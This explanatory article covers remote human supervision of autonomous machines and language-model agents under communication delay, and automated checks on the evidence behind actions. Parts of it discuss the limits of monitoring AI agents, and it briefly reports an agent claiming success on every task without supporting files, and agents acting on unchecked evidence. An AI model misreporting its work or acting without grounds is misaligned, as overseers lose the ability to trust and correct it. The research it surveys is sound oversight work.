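# Human supervision of autonomous systems under communication delay and degradation, and machine-side checks on evidence

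## What remote supervision and evidence checks are

Remote supervision means directing a machine from somewhere else, usually because people cannot safely or practically be where the machine is. Spacecraft, undersea vehicles, drones and robots in hazardous sites are all supervised this way. The operator is the person or team responsible for supervising the machine, and receives all information and sends all commands through a communication link. When that link is slow or interrupted, the machine has to act on its own estimate of its situation, and a wrong estimate can do as much damage as a wrong command. Engineers have therefore built automated checks that run on the machine's side of the link. Some check whether an action stays within limits people set beforehand, and others check whether the machine has enough evidence for what it is about to assume.

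### Supervisory control

The theory behind remote supervision grew out of experiments with mechanical arms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple handling task took when there was a delay between the person's movements and the arm's. They found that, under certain conditions, they could predict the time from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, attributed much of this predictability to a "move-and-wait" strategy that most operators adopted without instruction. They made one movement without feedback, waited for the result, and then made the next.

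If a job takes time T without delay and consists of N movements made without feedback, it takes roughly T + N × D when the round trip lasts D. Distance fixes D, so saving time requires reducing N by letting the machine do more between commands.

Ferrell and Sheridan drew this conclusion in "Supervisory control of remote manipulation" (IEEE Spectrum, 1967). In their proposal, a computer at the remote site would process sensor feedback and make the routine decisions, while a person would occasionally set subgoals, adjust the machine's parameters and make up for its limited judgement. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for a machine and steps in when needed. The machine closes its own control loop, which means that it reads its sensors and corrects its movements without waiting for anyone. Ferrell and Sheridan also proposed a computer at the operator's end that modelled the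 remote device, so that the operator could see a predicted response at once and the real one later.

One of the article's examples shows how the operator still contributes by dividing a task into steps. An arm must move block A to a new place, but block B is in the way. With the jaws and both blocks on a ten-by-ten grid, a brute-force search for the best sequence covers two million states. If the operator first tells the computer to move B out of the way and then to move A, the computer runs two searches of 20,000 states each.

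In experiments at the same laboratory, operators of a simulated arm could hand parts of the task to automatic routines, with the display switched off while a routine ran. When the routines had bugs, the operators kept calling the display back up for reassurance. A supervisor who cannot rely on a machine goes back to watching it, which a long delay or a broken link prevents. Ferrell and Sheridan recommended building in error traps and diagnostics, and the evidence checks now in use trace back distantly to that advice.

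Supervisory control has since spread to aircraft, power stations and factories, where the operator is close to the machine. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) lists it alongside shared control, in which the person and the machine work on the same task at once, and direct teleoperation, in which the person steers throughout.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can supervise a machine by approving each action before it happens, by watching with the power to intervene, or by reviewing the record afterwards. Engineers often call these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human after the loop. The words "oversight" and "control" are used loosely for all three, and Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, try to distinguish them. They define control as operational supervision that acts before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either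 happens after the event or is part of policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to avoid future ones. They use "supervision" to cover both.

Watching a system with the power to intervene has elements of both oversight and control. Manheim and Homewood class it as active oversight, and add that oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control. Their other examples fit one category more clearly. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for any person to follow, so engineers fix its limits in advance, which is control without human involvement during operation. A bank that discovers a fraud the next day and reverses the payment is exercising oversight.

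Each arrangement can become supervision in name only. A person who merely confirms what a computer has already worked out adds only the appearance of supervision. Watching fails when the system acts faster than the watcher can understand it. Review depends on finding the error and then being able to reverse it, and reversing it is often the harder part for remote machines. An irreversible action is one whose effect the machine cannot undo with the means it has, such as firing a bolt that releases a parachute. Deferred review, the human examination of what a machine did once contact returns, can explain such an action but not undo it.

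A common answer is a safe hold, in which the machine stops its task, protects itself and waits for instructions. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar failsafe, a self-driving car that pulls over and waits, and point out that it relies on an unstated assumption that someone will be there to notice. If the owner starts using the car for deliveries with no one inside, the failsafe still works as designed but may help nobody.

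### What a bad link takes away

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "oversight" more broadly than Manheim and Homewood do, to include correcting a system in real time. Their framework combines monitoring and intervention. Monitoring, the epistemic (knowledge) part, requires the right information to reach the operator, who has to notice it and read it correctly. Intervention, the causal part, requires an operator who is able to act and an action that is still feasible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, had already named the same pair as epistemic access and causal power, alongside self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that a person with no means of interfering can only watch a risk come true, and they treat a stop button that does not work as a "pseudo-option", a choice that makes no difference.

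This division helps classify what goes wrong on a link. Delay leaves the operator's information complete but out of date, and the first thing it takes away is the ability to intervene in fast events. If a message takes d seconds each way and the operator needs h seconds to decide, no command can affect an event that ends within 2d + h seconds of its first sign. For such events, even a working stop button is a pseudo-option. The operator can still intervene in slower problems, such as a battery that loses capacity over a week.

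When the data rate is low, an order to stop may still arrive promptly because it needs very few bits, but the link can't carry the images and measurements that would justify the order. Software on the machine usually selects what to send, and if it ranks the data that would reveal a problem as unimportant, the operator never sees them.

During an outage, when no message gets through, the operator can neither monitor the machine nor intervene. Only what the operator set up beforehand and what the machine recorded for later remain. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan listed noise and power limits separately from transmission delay, but real links mix these faults. A degraded link, which works but is slow, low-bandwidth, intermittent or jammed, can produce all of them within an hour.

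### Checking the action and checking the grounds

An action check is an automated test of whether a proposed action stays within set limits, whatever the reasons for it. For example, if a rover must keep out of a patch of soft sand, an action check can compare the planned path with the zone's boundary on a stored map and block any path that crosses it. An epistemic check is an automated test of whether the machine has adequate grounds for a belief it is about to act on, such as the rover's belief that it is outside the zone. A "belief" here can be a stored estimate of position that the next command depends on.

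The action check and the epistemic check can give different results when a rover's wheels slip. A rover that works out its position by counting wheel turns will store a wrong position if the wheels have been spinning on the spot. The action check uses that stored position, so it can pass a path that leads into the sand. An epistemic check would examine the estimate itself, including how old the last independent fix is and whether the camera data match the wheel count. The epistemic check can also pass when the action check fails, because a rover with an excellent position estimate can still plan a forbidden path.

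Runtime assurance is an architecture in which a simple verified monitor can override a complex unverified controller. It deals with safety boundaries and rules, and *Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, places the validity of the controller's picture of the world outside its scope. In practice the two are a bit less separate, because an engineer can include an epistemic check as a condition in an action check, as in the rule "do not drive while the position error may exceed five metres".

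When an epistemic check fails, the machine can enter a safe hold, ask the operator, or gather more evidence itself. Gathering evidence is an epistemic action, meaning one taken to gain information rather than to change the world. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) takes the term from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio and illustrates it with a Rubik's Cube. Turning the whole cube to see its far side doesn't solve any of it, but helps the player choose the next move. The paper distinguishes acquiring missing evidence, transforming existing evidence into a more useful form, and probing, which means provoking a new response. For example, a rover could acquire evidence by taking a fresh sighting of the Sun, transform it by laying two old images over one map, or probe by turning one wheel slightly and measuring the slip.

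An old rule from decision theory covers when to gather more evidence before deciding. For each available epistemic action, the machine estimates how much the later decision would be worth with the new evidence, subtracts the value lost in getting it, and compares the result with the value of deciding now. Liu and colleagues add that such a rule can only rank the options that designers have provided. For example, a machine cannot choose a second way of measuring its position if it doesn't have one. Some epistemic actions, such as drilling into a rock, are themselves irreversible and need their own action check.

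### Language-model agents and reasoning traces

Much of the newest work on evidence concerns software agents built on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to a request. An agent combines such a model with tools, memory and decision logic so that it can search a database, run a command or direct a robot over many steps. Before answering or acting, the model typically writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that an explanation in ordinary language, including a reasoning trace, may help a person follow an action but should point to things the person can inspect independently, such as logs and test results, rather than serve as the evidence itself.

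Machine-side checks on evidence are urgently needed because fewer people check each step. *Soei* (2026) examined software work by agents in which every episode ended with a human, yet about one in four episodes that changed code ended unverified. Agents that run for hours and deploy their own changes don't have a human at the end to review their work.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows clearly that a permitted action can lack grounds. In its example, an agent must refund a duplicate charge. The agent picks the right charge and amount, the system allows the refund, and the payment succeeds. The refund passes every action check, even though the agent never looked up whether the charge was a duplicate. To catch such cases, the researchers keep a ledger of provenance, which records where each piece of evidence came from, when, and by what instrument or step. An amount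 read from one charge does not count as evidence about another, even if the two figures match. An action is supported only if every fact it requires was on the ledger before the agent acted.

Ten combinations of model and surrounding software were tested on 656 cases. When asked whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, the agents were right between 78% and 98% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take one correct action, success fell to between 31% and 61%. Agents usually carried out a single action reliably once they had the required evidence, so the weakness was mostly in obtaining that evidence. The scoring used only observable steps, not the reasoning trace.

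*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the epistemic check. It considers every situation that could have produced what the agent observed. A claim is settled if it holds in all of them, refuted if it holds in none, and open otherwise. For the rover, these situations are the positions consistent with its measurements, and the claim "I am outside the zone" is settled only if all of those positions lie outside the sand.

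Zhao and colleagues call an action licensed if each claim behind it meets one of three conditions: the evidence settles it, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent has disclosed the doubt while the action can still be undone. Their agents work in offices and online shops, with a user available. Under the same standard, a machine in an outage can rely only on the first condition, because nobody can answer a question or object to a disclosure. It has to wait unless its own evidence settles every claim.

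They also prove that, until an agent asks someone, it will act equally often in two situations if nothing it can look up differs between them. Their experiments support this. They told agents to cancel a reservation for a named customer when two reservations matched. When the search displayed one record and included the other only in a count, 23 of 36 earlier agents cancelled in more than half of their runs, and many mentioned the count in their reasoning but went ahead anyway. Better reasoning led the newest models to always open the second record, and they then never cancelled. But it could not help them when the search returned one record with no sign of another, and they cancelled in over 90% of those runs.

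### One idea under many names

"Machine-side epistemic check" is a description rather than an established term. Several fields study these tests under different names. Control engineers study fault detection, which compares readings with expected values to find a broken part. Navigation specialists study integrity monitoring, which tests whether a position estimate can be trusted to within a stated error. In robotics, self-assessment means a robot's estimate of its own chance of success. In software engineering, runtime monitoring tests a program's behaviour as it runs. Results from one field do not transfer easily to another, since an error bound in metres and a probability of success measure different things.

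Research on language-model agents has added its own terms. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) requires "epistemic prudence", meaning that a system without enough knowledge switches to safer defaults or refers the case to a person. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) requires "machine-checkable evidence" before a claim enters a report. A baseline agent had reported success on every task but produced no supporting files.

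A more general term for this last approach is evidence gating, which means holding an action back until the evidence for it is complete. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes one such gate, ECLoop, which postpones a coding agent's commitment and returns a list of what is missing. After three postponements for the same target, the gate lets the action through and records the unmet conditions. That is a reasonable compromise for code that a programmer can later revert, but if a spacecraft were about to fire a release bolt, the gate would have to keep blocking the action by default while evidence was missing.

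## How delay and lost contact limit a supervisor

### The time budget

With a working link, an intervention takes 2d + h, the one-way delay in each direction plus the time the operator needs to decide. If the machine must first wait for contact, for a time w, the whole intervention takes

w + d + h + d.

A supervisor's reply is useful only if it arrives before the situation can turn bad, counting from the first sign of trouble. On a slow link, the communication delay includes the time needed to transmit all the data as well as the signal's travel time. If the contact window closes during the review, the supervisor has to wait for the next one before replying.

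NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gives the top wheel speed of the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance as 4.2 cm/s. Suppose a rover drives at that speed in continuous contact with Earth, the one-way delay is 12 minutes, and the operator needs 10 minutes to decide. If the rover takes a picture that shows a problem, it goes another 30 m before the picture reaches Earth, and about 86 m in total before the "stop" command arrives, 34 minutes after the picture was taken. An instant decision would only cut the total to 60 m. If the picture showed a hazard 20 m ahead, the rover would reach it in eight minutes, while the picture was still on its way.

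Real rovers cover less ground than this when they drive themselves. Curiosity averages 15 to 18 m an hour because it stops repeatedly to take and analyse images, so it would go about 10 m in 34 minutes. Perseverance analyses images while its wheels turn and covers about 110 m an hour, or 62 m in the same time. Its better self-driving therefore also increases the distance it can travel before anyone on Earth can stop it.

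A command that arrives in time can also be wrong because it is based on an outdated view. In this example, the operator's view will be 34 minutes old when the command takes effect. An order to turn left around a rock is wrong if the rover has already passed the rock. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* raises the same problem for commands that queue up during an outage.

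*Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari et al., 2020) compares the speed of the command loop with the speed of events to decide when a spacecraft needs autonomy. If the loop is slower than the events it has to control, operators can still prepare commands in advance when those events are predictable. When they are not, the spacecraft needs autonomy. The paper's example is Deep Impact, a mission that sent a probe into a comet about 7 km across at 10 km/s. Because the probe was moving so fast and nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit from Earth beforehand, it had to steer itself on the final approach.

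### When review takes longer than the signal

It is natural to blame distance for slow interventions, but at the Moon most of the time goes on people. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, simulated a repair robot near the lunar south pole that must ask Earth before it takes one kind of irreversible action. Light needs 1.271 seconds each way. The researchers added 3 seconds per leg for relaying and ground processing, which makes 4.27 seconds, and allowed 300 seconds for flight controllers to review the request:

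2 × 4.27 + 300 ≈ 308.5 seconds.

Light travel takes about 2.5 seconds, less than 1% of the total, while review takes 97%. A perfect link with no delay would save 8.5 seconds. The 300 seconds for review is a planning assumption rather than a measurement of real controllers, who might take much longer over a fault they had never seen.

Lost contact can delay a reply far longer than the signal's travel time does. In most of the simulated missions, Earth sets below the robot's horizon 925 seconds after the start and stays there for 13.4 days, so the robot must send a request within the first 616.5 seconds to get a reply before Earth sets. A robot that sends a request ten minutes into the mission gets its answer about five minutes later, but one that sends it at eleven minutes waits almost two weeks, although the distance to Earth has hardly changed.

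### Delay and outages by setting

Mars has the longest delays of the settings compared here. NASA puts the one-way delay at about 4 minutes when Earth and Mars are closest and about 24 minutes when they are farthest apart. Solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between the two planets, also interrupts contact roughly every 26 months. The most recent conjunction lasted from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to Scientific American. During the November 2023 conjunction, NASA deliberately sent no commands to its Mars spacecraft for two weeks, because hot gas from the Sun could have corrupted a command and made a spacecraft behave unexpectedly.

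Putting the operators in orbit around Mars would remove most of the delay but not the gaps in contact. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* that, from one proposed orbit, a landing site in the northern hemisphere would be in view for an average of 7 hours 50 minutes and then out of view for an average of 16 hours 46 minutes. If a fault occurred at a random moment in such a gap, the crew would hear of it more than eight hours later on average, unless a satellite relayed the signal.

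Shorter outages can come at awkward moments. When the crewed Artemis II mission flew around the Moon on 6 April 2026, the Moon was due to block its radio signals from 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time. According to the log in NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, the spacecraft came closest to the lunar surface at 7:00 p.m., during the outage. Four days later it lost contact again during re-entry, when hot ionised gas surrounded the capsule, and it could not stop to wait for the link to return. Without astronauts on board to deal with problems, the spacecraft would have had only its own software to rely on.

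The loss of the Mars orbiter MAVEN shows that operators may get little warning before an outage. Ars Technica's *After 11 years at Mars, NASA's MAVEN spacecraft went out* (2026) recounts that on 6 December 2025 the orbiter passed behind Mars, a routine event that should have lasted less than an hour. Its last readings had shown all subsystems working normally (NASA, 2025), but ground stations received no signal when it should have reappeared. The project manager told CBS News that there had been no sign of a problem in the preceding week. Engineers later pieced together fragments of data from recorded radio signals. According to *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*, these showed that the orbiter had emerged from behind the planet in a protective safe mode, spinning about 2.7 times a minute. Solar conjunction then interrupted the rescue attempts, and NASA gave up on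 the spacecraft in June 2026. Faster review could not have helped, because the trouble developed while the orbiter was out of contact.

Radio fades quickly in seawater, so underwater vehicles without a cable usually communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. A vehicle 3 km from its ship therefore has a one-way delay of 2 seconds, longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon. Sound also carries little data. At 5 kilobits per second, for example, a 100-kilobyte image would take 160 seconds to send, while a short status message would arrive in little more than the 2-second delay.

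For a drone 10 km away, the radio travel time of about 33 microseconds is negligible. The danger is jamming, in which someone deliberately blocks the signal with interference. The jammer chooses when the outage begins and how long it lasts, so the operator can't look up the timing in advance, as they can for Earth setting at the lunar pole. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 600 metres during a 30-second outage.

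The table assumes a five-minute review and a link that is working when trouble starts.

| Setting | One-way delay | Intervention time | What can add a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 10 km, by radio | 0.03 milliseconds | 5 min | Jamming, for an unknown time |
| Undersea vehicle at 3 km, short message by sound | 2 s | 5 min 4 s | Noise, or moving out of range |
| Robot at the lunar south pole | 4.27 s, including processing | 5 min 9 s | Earth below the horizon, 13.4 days in the simulated case |
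| Mars at its closest | 4 min | 13 min | No relay satellite in view, possibly for hours |
| Mars at its farthest | 24 min | 53 min | Solar conjunction, two to three weeks |

Mars is the only setting where the signals take longer than the review. In the others, an operator can intervene sooner only by deciding faster or avoiding the outage.

### Steering through a delay

When a person steers a robot directly, each decision takes a fraction of a second, so even delays that short matter. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers use a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a set route as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the volunteers drove more slowly and strayed further from the route.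 The step from 200 to 300 milliseconds was the first to produce a statistically significant change in either measure.

The volunteers also wore caps that recorded their brain activity. Signals associated with mental workload changed significantly between 100 and 200 milliseconds of delay, which suggests that people were working harder before their driving got worse. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between 400 and 500 milliseconds and concluded that the volunteers had reached a limit. But with only ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest further decline. The 200-to-300-millisecond threshold could also shift with more participants or a different route.

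Operators can tolerate longer delays when handling objects, depending on how precise the work is. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly*, tested a robot arm that an operator moved with a hand-held stylus, which pushed back when the arm touched something. One experienced operator did 20 trials under each condition, each time picking up a metal block and fitting it into a slot with 2 mm of tolerance.

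| Force feedback | One-way delay | Picked up the block | Fitted it into the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 s | 85% | 40% |
| Yes | 0 s | 95% | 90% |
| Yes | 0.5 s | 95% | 90% |
| Yes | 1.0 s | 95% | 65% |

Delay did not make picking up the block harder, but a 1.0-second delay made the fitting harder because the operator felt each contact two seconds after the movement that caused it. Pagliara and colleagues therefore treat 0.5 seconds as the limit for their system. The drop from 90% to 65% is a difference of five trials out of twenty, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if delay had no effect. The effect of force feedback is much clearer. The operator did worse with no delay and no sense of touch than with touch and a one-second delay, so for this task, having force feedback mattered more than avoiding a one-second delay.

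### Move and wait

With longer delays, people stop steering continuously and adopt the move-and-wait strategy that Ferrell described. Ferrell had used an arm that could only move in a plane and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with a more realistic arm that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. Black created a 3.5-second delay by running a single video tape through two recorders, the first recording the scene and the second playing it back.

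Three students stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and placed plates over pegs in 360 trials, half of them with the delay. All three began to move and wait without being told to. They made large, careless movements to carry an object across the table, then many small ones to position it, each followed by a wait. As in Ferrell's work, task time rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay added the most time to the final positioning, which required the most precision.

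Waiting was difficult because the students had to hold their arms still for 3.5 seconds, and even breathing could move the control enough to spoil an alignment. The mechanical arm gave no force feedback, so they sometimes pressed its jaws into the table without realising and couldn't work out why it would no longer move sideways. Black stopped any trial with a serious mistake and ran it again later, so his times measure how much delay slows successful work, but not how often it causes a failure.

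The strategy becomes slower as distance increases. Ten waits add 35 seconds to a task with Black's 3.5-second delay, but four hours on Mars when the round trip is 24 minutes. Delays also add up when an operator has to approve a machine's decisions one at a time. With the 34-minute intervention time from the rover example, twenty approvals would take more than eleven hours, even if each decision came with only a short explanation.

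Move-and-wait also depends on nothing important changing during the wait. Black's blocks stayed where they were, but a vehicle on a slope may keep sliding. This may explain why researchers disagree about the strategy. *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021) cites later experiments in which move-and-wait was ineffective even with delays of about 0.3 seconds, while Black's students completed their tasks with a delay more than ten times as long.

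Delay also makes it harder for capable people to work together. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, by Mavrakis, Law and Shum, summarises research in which astronauts on the International Space Station performed worse, had lower mood and felt more stress when working with a 50-second delay. In simulated missions on the ground, mission controllers also had heavier workloads, more stress and some failed tasks, and crews did not always acknowledge commands. The paper gives no effect sizes, so the scale of these harms is unclear.

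Astronauts in the space station research recommended giving crews more autonomy and reducing back-and-forth messages. One expected that a crew on the way to Mars would not discuss each step of a procedure with the ground. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan had recommended much the same for machines.

### What predictive displays and better links can recover

A predictive display uses the kind of operator-side model that Ferrell and Sheridan proposed. The operator steers a simulated robot while the same commands travel to the real one. Some displays draw the predicted position over the delayed video so the operator can compare the two. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites a test with 57 participants in which a simple display of this kind improved performance by 20%.

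Newer systems also predict what the operator intends to do. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) describes a system that uses the driver's eye movements to help predict the intended path. In simulated driving, the system made the vehicle easier to manoeuvre and reduced the driver's mental burden when the delay exceeded 200 milliseconds, close to the delay at which Chen and colleagues saw performance fall.

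*Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* describes a method for delays of one to two seconds. The robot predicts the operator's movements over the next few seconds and acts on the prediction before the actual commands arrive, so the operator sees real video that matches what they are doing at that moment. This makes control feel immediate, but if the prediction is wrong, the robot has already acted on it before the operator can object.

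All of these methods predict the effects of the operator's own commands, so they cannot show a rock that the camera has not yet recorded or a wheel that began to slip after the robot sent its last image. Prediction therefore gives the operator no extra time to respond to such surprises. It is also harder outdoors, where the ground is irregular. *Towards Real-Time Generation of Delay-Compensated Video Feeds for Outdoor Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2024) notes that very few researchers have tried delay compensation on field robots.

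Better links can reduce outages more than they can reduce delay. At Mars, the length of the outage depends partly on the radio frequency, because the Sun interferes less with higher frequencies. As a rough guide, McBrayer and colleagues treat the commonly used X-band as unreliable when Mars appears within 2.3 degrees of the Sun in the sky, and the higher-frequency Ka-band as unreliable only within 1 degree. In their calculations for conjunctions from 2034 to 2049, Mars spends an average of 11.8 days within 2 degrees of the Sun and 2.9 days within 1 degree.

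A relay spacecraft could avoid the outage. McBrayer and colleagues considered placing one on Earth's orbit, far ahead of or behind the planet, where it could see Mars past the Sun. The longer route would add about five minutes to the one-way delay. If the direct delay were 22 minutes, signals would take about 27 minutes each way, and an intervention with a ten-minute review would take about 64 minutes. That is too slow to stop a rover before it hits a rock, but fast enough to address slower faults that could otherwise go unattended until the conjunction ended.

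## Why operators cannot read every reasoning step

An operator who reads an agent's whole reasoning trace could stop a bad action before it happens, but the trace can take too long to send. Even with a better link, which shortens only the sending time, the trace can take too long to read, people's attention slips, and the trace may leave out what actually determined the action.

### Sending and reading the trace

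Language models handle text in tokens, short pieces that average about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes, or 640 kilobits, and contains roughly 15,000 words. Underwater sound links can be as slow as 1 kilobit per second at long range, and at that rate the trace takes almost 11 minutes to arrive. At 250 words a minute, a normal adult reading speed for ordinary prose, an operator then needs an hour to read it.

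Real records can be much longer. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected 100 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. The history before the user objected to something averaged 53,943 tokens, including the agent's messages and command results.

Even a simple question can produce a long record. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, while trying to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The example comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), which presents a tool for navigating such logs. The tool also lets a user return the agents to an earlier point and try again, but this would not free a rover that had already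 driven into sand.

The table applies the same conversion rates to all three cases.

| Record | Sending at 1 kilobit per second | Sending at 1 megabit per second | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, one quiz question | 5 min | 0.3 s | 29 min |
| Example trace of 20,000 tokens | 11 min | 0.6 s | 1 h |
| Average coding session | 29 min | 1.7 s | 2 h 42 min |

Compression might shrink the text to a third of its size and save some transmission time, but the operator still has to read all of it. In the Mars rover example with a 12-minute one-way delay, replacing the ten-minute decision with an hour of reading raises the intervention time from 34 to 84 minutes. At top speed, the rover would travel about 212 m before a "stop" command arrived, instead of 86 m.

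People also read more slowly than models write. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, an hour of its output takes about nine hours to read. Several readers could divide the text, but an error often starts far from where it shows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of its two collections, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and the gap before it showed in the result was typically two-thirds of the run. A reader who saw only the last third might notice that something was wrong without seeing where it started.

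Wang and colleagues excluded seven logs longer than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". The average session that Sun and colleagues collected was close to that limit.

### Attention

Lisanne Bainbridge described an older form of this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Automating routine work leaves people to supervise it, but takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable automation less closely and tend to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Vigilance decline compounds both problems, because people get worse at noticing a rare signal the longer they watch for it. If one trace in 200 contained a serious error and each took an hour to read, an operator would read for about five working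 weeks between errors.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people oversee an agent when the work is short and the link is perfect. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, its code passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The researchers had warned the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

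The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so an operator's confidence would be a poor guide to whether a review had worked.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code more than they were required to, but they often used tests that could not have exposed the mistake. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

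Feedback helped participants fix more silent defects. The share they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, although practice may explain part of the gain. Vigilance after a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence at most.

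Trained flight controllers would probably do better than these participants, some of whom said that the tasks felt unimportant. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Success also varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. But the participants had advantages that a remote operator lacks. Each task involved a single function, the code was in front of them, and they could run a test and see the result at once.

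### Approval requests

Operators can avoid reading the whole trace if the machine asks them to approve each action, but then they are interrupted many times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on a mode that allows every action without asking. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

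In 31 of the reports, some of which may also be among the 80, the request did not make clear what the action would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving the script permits every command in it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. A command to open a valve can be harmless or disastrous depending on which other valves the machine opened an hour earlier.

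Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, adds that if a person only has to approve or reject an action, someone who understands nothing about it can meet the requirement.

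Developers have tried to reduce permission requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its coding agent asks 84% less often when it works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. At that rate, a session that would otherwise have 300 requests would still have 48, and the method depends on someone setting the sandbox's limits correctly. Without such limits, developers usually use a second language model to review requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users may have little or no control over that reviewer.

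Many organisations keep human review workable by keeping runs short. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people responsible for 86 agent systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about run length, 68% said their agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks, and the 2025 figures may date quickly because the field is changing fast.

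Over 90% of the agents served people rather than other software, so users could check the work directly. Checking the work of a remote machine this way is far slower. If each review took 34 minutes, like each intervention in the Mars rover example, a 1,000-step task reviewed every ten steps would need about 57 hours of review.

### Many machines, few helpers

A team can also fall behind when the link is fast and each request is short, if enough machines send requests at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city. The cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

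Waymo runs driverless taxis there. The cars can send questions to a remote team when their software finds a situation unclear, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes what went wrong. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

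Suppose 20 helpers each take 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 30 questions a minute, but at 60 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. A team that is more than large enough for a normal day, when cars run into trouble at different times, may still be far too small when one cause affects the whole fleet. A jammer could cause the same overload with a group of drones, or a solar storm with a constellation of satellites.

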